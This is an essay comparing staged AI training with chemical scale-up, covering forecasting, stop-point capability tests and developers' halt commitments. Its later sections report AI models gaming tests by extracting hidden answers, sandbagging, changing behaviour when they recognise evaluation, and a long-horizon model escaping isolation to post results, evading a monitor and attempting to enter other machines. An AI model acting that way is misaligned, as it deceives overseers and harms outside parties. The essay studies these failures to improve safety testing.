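Gopher and Chinchilla, two models from before 2023, were a step apart in effective compute but not in raw compute. Wei and colleagues list both at 5 × 10²³ operations. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla had 70 billion, so Chinchilla must have trained on about four times as many tokens. The 2022 formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

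The size of the step from Gopher to Chinchilla depends on how Gopher's developers would have spent extra compute. To match Chinchilla's loss, they would have needed about 2.2 times the compute if they added only data, and about 3.4 times if they enlarged the model and the data equally. The larger figure is close to a fourfold interval that would require a new test, while the smaller is only about halfway there. A measure based on coding or biology instead of loss could give a different figure.

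RL makes raw compute an even less useful measure of how large a step is. Khatri and colleagues report that the RL training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. Quadrupling the RL compute would have increased total compute by only about 11%, which a developer that counted only the total would see as almost no step. Yet on the curve above, a fourfold increase in RL compute can take a model from a fifth of its eventual gain to four-fifths.

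Effective compute would reflect that gain if the developer measured it on the right tasks after RL, but it would then describe a model that already exists. To plan the next step, the developer has to know beforehand how much a new method will help, which means testing it on small models and hoping that the benefit carries over to larger ones. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that it sometimes won't.

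A developer could follow the chemist's rule more closely by changing the training recipe and the model's size separately. Before scaling up, it would train a small model with the new data and methods, then run the full set of capability tests on that model and an old one of the same size. This costs little compared with a frontier run, and it shows which differences come from the recipe, except those that appear only in large models.

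### Getting more warning from a small model

Scaling up in steps can miss a danger in chemistry as well as in AI training. The decompositions in the worked example and at the blending plant gave no sign during normal running. Unpredictable abilities in AI models are therefore not enough on their own to invalidate the comparison.

Chemists address this problem by heating a small sample well above the temperature planned for the process. The equivalent for a small model is to give it more help than it would normally get, such as fine-tuning for the task, better tools or many more attempts. On one planning task, the base model that Cheng and colleagues used solved 3.8% of problems per attempt but 34% within 1,024 attempts. After RL on maths, it solved 9.9% per attempt. The repeated attempts had shown that the model could already solve many of the problems before this training.

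*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) forecasts pass rates from pre-training compute by fitting a separate curve for each number of attempts. According to the paper, developers can adjust that number to make results more predictable. More attempts also help with the problem OpenAI had in 2023, because they reveal successes too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

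This kind of stress test has limits. Cheng and colleagues compared a model's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 attempts at each. About 13% of the later solutions used a strategy absent from the base model's attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies might have turned up in a larger sample, but a developer working from 16 attempts would have missed them. Anyone relying on such a test must also assume that the model is doing its best, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

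The larger difference is that a chemist who finds a decomposition at 130 °C can keep the process well below that temperature, while a developer whose small model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts has no comparable limit to set. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer for much the same reason. Some researchers hope to get earlier warning by measuring a model's internal mechanisms, which can change at a different time from its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism.

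Developers can still improve their forecasts by writing them down and checking them. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped that others would do the same. A public record of such predictions would show which abilities a developer can forecast and over what range, much as a laboratory's log of scale-ups would show how accurate its temperature predictions are.

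METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leading developers, would require a company to write a safety case before training a leading model further. The safety case would use test results and scaling laws to justify a forecast that the next scale-up will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections. A third party would have to approve it, and the company would have to halt development at the limit set in the safety case. The template also calls for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

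The template leaves the company to justify how large a scale-up would be safe. A sensible limit is the largest scale-up over which the company's forecasts of the ability in question have already proved right, using a similar recipe. For loss, that may be a thousandfold or more, though loss is not itself a dangerous ability. For coding skill during RL, Cheng and colleagues' results would not justify even a doubling without an intermediate test.

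## Can a test at a stop point find the danger and halt the work?

A poor forecast does less harm if a test at the next stop point reveals the danger and someone then halts the work. In a laboratory, a thermometer often reveals the danger, and a supervisor has the authority to halt the experiment.

A thermometer measures the heat that leads to a runaway reaction, and nothing in the flask can deliberately distort the reading. A capability test records whether a model completed certain tasks under certain conditions. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the tester gave it a poor prompt, too few tools or too little time.

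### What a low score can hide

Chemists get misleading readings too, for instance from a probe in a cold spot, and can check them with a second probe. A tester can check a low score by fine-tuning the model for the task, but this is slow and expensive. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relays a 2025 Financial Times report, says OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The company's safety report on o3-mini mentioned that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no comparable result for newer models. Testing time had reportedly shrunk from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3.

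Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said automation had helped the company find a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves time on tests that a computer can run and score, but it can't show how a model would behave after fine-tuning that no one has done.

In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for more dangerous future models, with a list of precautions against underestimating their abilities. Testers would read the failed attempts to see whether the model was trying, and fine-tune it on the test where they could. They would also run the test on models of several sizes, because a sudden drop in a larger model's score might mean that it was doing badly on purpose. A developer who has trained a series of models already has the smaller ones needed for this comparison.

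A high score can be just as hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

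| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to about five and a half working years. If a policy called for a halt at 50 hours, the model would pass on the first row's estimate and fail on the other two. METR calls none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on a forecast from earlier models, which the test at a stop point is supposed to check.

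A chemist whose temperature probe slipped during a run repeats it at the same size. AI developers could adopt the same rule and not move to the next training stage after a test that nobody can score. This would make the stop point stricter, and unclear scores are no reason to abandon the comparison between experimental scale-up and staged training.

METR took some comfort from the cheating because it was easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, if a flask stays cool while a chemist adds a reagent, the reaction may be under control or may not have started. The chemist can find out by drawing a sample and measuring the unreacted material. METR says that checking whether a model is hiding misbehaviour requires deep access to the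 developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

### When a model recognises the test

A model recognises a test if its written reasoning or internal activity represents the situation as a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported how often o3 wrote, during one stage of RL, that it was in an alignment test. This rose from 2% to 20.6% of attempts on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests.

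The zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers counted only remarks about a test of alignment, and a hard engineering problem doesn't resemble one. When OpenAI reanalyzed the data in March 2026, it also counted broader reasoning about who might grade or monitor the work, and found that such reasoning had increased on both kinds of test.

Newer models recognise tests more often, though researchers measure this in different ways. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which the model's internal activity linked recognition of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. OpenAI reported more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi). *Like US models, Chinese AI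 is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models also went from almost no recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters at a stop point only if it changes the result, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. The test checked whether a model heeds a warning it meets partway through a task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, and all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

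The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen told the model that it was being evaluated, and its performance did not change significantly. Telling it the right or the wrong purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models are a small sample.

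An informal experiment found the error that safety researchers usually fear, in which a test understates the danger. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of attempts. After peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. A developer who relied on the 7% figure would underestimate the problem almost fivefold. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

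If a thermometer always reads 2 K low, a chemist can correct it by adding 2 K. Nobody can correct a model's test results that way while the error changes sign between models and between tests. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which is a form of calibration. Outsiders are also checking the company's tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research organisation Transluce, describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of how well its alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

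More realistic tests also help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents an OpenAI method that imitates a model's use before release. Models suspected a test in these simulations about as rarely as they do in real use, and less often than in traditional tests. The method depends on the imitation staying convincing, however. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that when models recognise a test, the company can overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour. Infobae adds that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next, even if it is built from real conversations, because the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. A developer therefore has to renew its tests as its models improve, whereas a chemist can use the same thermometer for new reactions.

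Most of these experiments concern how a model behaves. In a capability test, the worry is *sandbagging*, or doing badly on purpose. One of the o3 tests resembled a real stop point because the testers told the model that scoring above a certain level would block its release. The share of attempts with misaligned behaviour rose from 1.7% at the end of the RL stage to 10.8% in the released version. At that rate, a tester could still find the ability by repeating the test and keeping the best score. This would not work if the model sandbagged every time.

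Anthropic's sketches propose checking more directly, by altering the model's internal activity so that it behaves as if nobody were watching, then seeing whether its score goes up. The plan was for a hypothetical future model, and Anthropic wrote that none of its sketches fully dealt with the problem.

The comparison with a thermometer therefore fails for models that can recognise a test and change their behaviour in response. A stop point can still work if the developer accepts a low score as a pass only with separate evidence that the model was trying. If a model could consistently underperform on purpose and evade every check of its effort, stop points based on its scores would be useless.

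### Failures that take longer than the test

Tests can also miss a danger because they are too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for a very long time. After testing it, OpenAI let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways the tests had not shown. On one task it was supposed to report its results only within the company, but it spent an hour looking for a way around its isolation and then posted them on a public site. On another it evaded an automated check on its actions and openly explained that it was doing so. Earlier models had usually stopped at such obstacles.

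A half-hour test would have missed the hour-long search no matter how often OpenAI repeated the test, just as a short chemical run can miss a slow decomposition. Other failures are rare but can happen at any time. If one occurs on average once in 100 hours of work, fifty one-hour tests have a 39% chance of showing it, while staff who run the model for 1,000 hours should see it about ten times.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, since each step can look acceptable on its own. It then reran a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low severity. One miss was a failed attempt to enter other employees' machines, which a stricter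 reviewer might have rated as more severe. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

The limited release worked much like a small batch in a scale series, because few people had access when the trouble appeared. The episode supports having a stop point each time before more people get access, with tests that last about as long as the real work. It also shows that staff will sometimes find a danger that the test run before they got access missed.

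Feakins and colleagues think that developers rely too heavily on such tests. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the case for its safety. An AI developer could similarly change its training data or methods to limit what a model learns about weapons. Chemists take the same approach when they dilute a mixture until it can't heat itself dangerously, which still works if the thermometer breaks.

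### Testing a checkpoint in place of the final model

A model may also change after the test. In the 2025 dispute reported by The Decoder, a former OpenAI technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then kept developing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Both positions are reasonable, because testing a checkpoint can serve two purposes. Partway through a training run, when only an earlier version of the model exists, the result helps the developer decide about the next stretch of training. Before a release, the result is evidence about a product, so the developer has to show that the version it tested is close enough to the one it will sell.

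The later stages of training can change a model's behavior substantially. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the end of the RL stage to 0.7% in the released version, while in the sandbagging test they became more common. A lot of training, including alignment training, separated the two versions, so these figures don't refute what OpenAI said about its late checkpoints. But a developer should still measure how similar a checkpoint is to the released model rather than assume they are similar.

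An earlier version of a model can also be more dangerous than the released one. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. A capability test on such a version errs on the safe side because it overestimates the released model's ability.

This difference requires only a stricter stop point. The developer can run a short set of tests on both versions, then repeat the full set if the scores differ more than they do between repeated runs of the same version. Similarly, a chemist who sampled the flask an hour before the end of a reaction would still analyse the finished product.

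### Where the harm falls

Quenching a reaction eliminates the reactive material, but halting a training run leaves a saved model with every ability it has gained so far. A dangerous model would therefore remain a hazard after training stopped, like the nickel compound at Texas Tech, which detonated after the reaction was over. However, 5 g of explosive can detonate only once, in one room, while anyone who copies a model can run it in many places and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

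Withdrawing a result soon after it is made public can still be too late. OpenAI's long-horizon model publicly posted a better way to train a small language model. OpenAI soon withdrew the result, but other people had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries on the same benchmark cited it, including one from a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which built on the idea. This result was harmless, but a new method of attack could have spread just as fast.

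Theft is a danger even if the developer never releases the model. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models according to their abilities. If a model could help people with basic training make known biological weapons, developers should guard against opportunistic theft. Protection should hold against well-funded teams if the model could replace the few experts able to design new biological weapons, and against leading states if it could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

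The person who decides whether to continue an AI test also has less to lose than a chemist does. The student who scaled up the nickel compound lost three fingers. Chemical accidents can hurt outsiders too, as the one at MFG Chemical did, but someone standing next to a flask has a strong personal reason to heed a bad sign. OpenAI's staff were in no physical danger when its models broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had no say in the test. California has since sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and that the company puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's leaders risk lawsuits and their reputations, but those consequences come long after the decision.

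A developer can follow the University of Minnesota's advice to contain the worst case if its isolation and security would keep the model from escaping and a thief from stealing it. The developer should have those protections in place before training begins. This moves the stop point earlier, but the comparison with exploratory experiments still holds. It fails if the protections would not hold or if the company publishes the model's weights, because stopping later cannot recall the copies.

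### Who can halt the work

A supervisor who approves a larger batch often wants the product as much as the chemist does. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve each Risk Report, have the same conflict of interest with far more money at stake. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway.

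Anthropic has added some checks on these officers. At least 200 employees see the complete report, staff can report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its procedures, though not whether its decisions were right. A full outside review of a report is required only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information, but the Trust can request one at any time.

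A dispute over Mythos 5.2 shows how hard it is for a developer to judge whether it has crossed its own limit. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be crossed in several ways, one of which is AI doubling the pace of progress. METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but thezvi objects that the company could not be confident of that after METR's report.

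Anthropic has a partial defence. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close, and Anthropic's policy distinguishes the pace of AI progress from the productivity of researchers. But in July 2026 Anthropic also specified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress held steady only because AI tools were offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. The change fits the stated aim of detecting when progress accelerates sharply. It also makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic wrote the limit it has to obey. A chemist whose reading is 1.9 against a limit of 2, but whose true value could be 3, should treat the batch as over the limit.

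A company that judges its own work needs a stricter stop point, with an outside reviewer who can withhold approval. A laboratory needs the same when its supervisor is eager for the product.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic promises to delay its work in two situations. Both involve *highly capable* models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
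|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their protections |
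| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful developers stopped while others continued, they could no longer do useful safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company says this situation has not yet arisen.

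Every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. The argument also works only if stopping would raise the total risk, and the existence of a careless rival doesn't establish that. Suppose, for illustration, that two developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is 9.75%. If one stops and the other carries on as before, the risk falls to 5%. Stopping makes matters worse only if it nearly doubles the other developer's risk, to more than 9.75%. That could happen if the rival depended on the first developer's safety research, but the company that wants to continue should have to show it. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to set out such reasoning whenever the company relies on it.

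The burden of proof is another weakness. Anthropic must delay only once it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes in the policy that it will often lack enough information. When in doubt, the company may therefore continue, whereas a chemist should repeat the run or go back to a smaller one.

Chemists also feel pressure from ambition and deadlines. A student may need a compound before the funding runs out, and a rival group may publish first. But if the rival group skips its intermediate batches and has an explosion, the damage stays mostly in its own building, so its recklessness gives a careful chemist no safety reason to hurry. An AI developer can sincerely believe that hurrying is safer when a competitor is reckless, because a catastrophe caused by that competitor could reach everybody.

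A university can also close a laboratory whatever its rivals are doing. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement for AI is probably for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether it is good enough. No such body had authority over all the leading developers when Anthropic wrote its policy. In the 2026 pauses, companies stopped for weeks without waiting for competitors, so the comparison with a supervisor's approval holds for short halts. It fails for a halt long enough for a company to lose its lead, unless someone can require its competitors to stop too.
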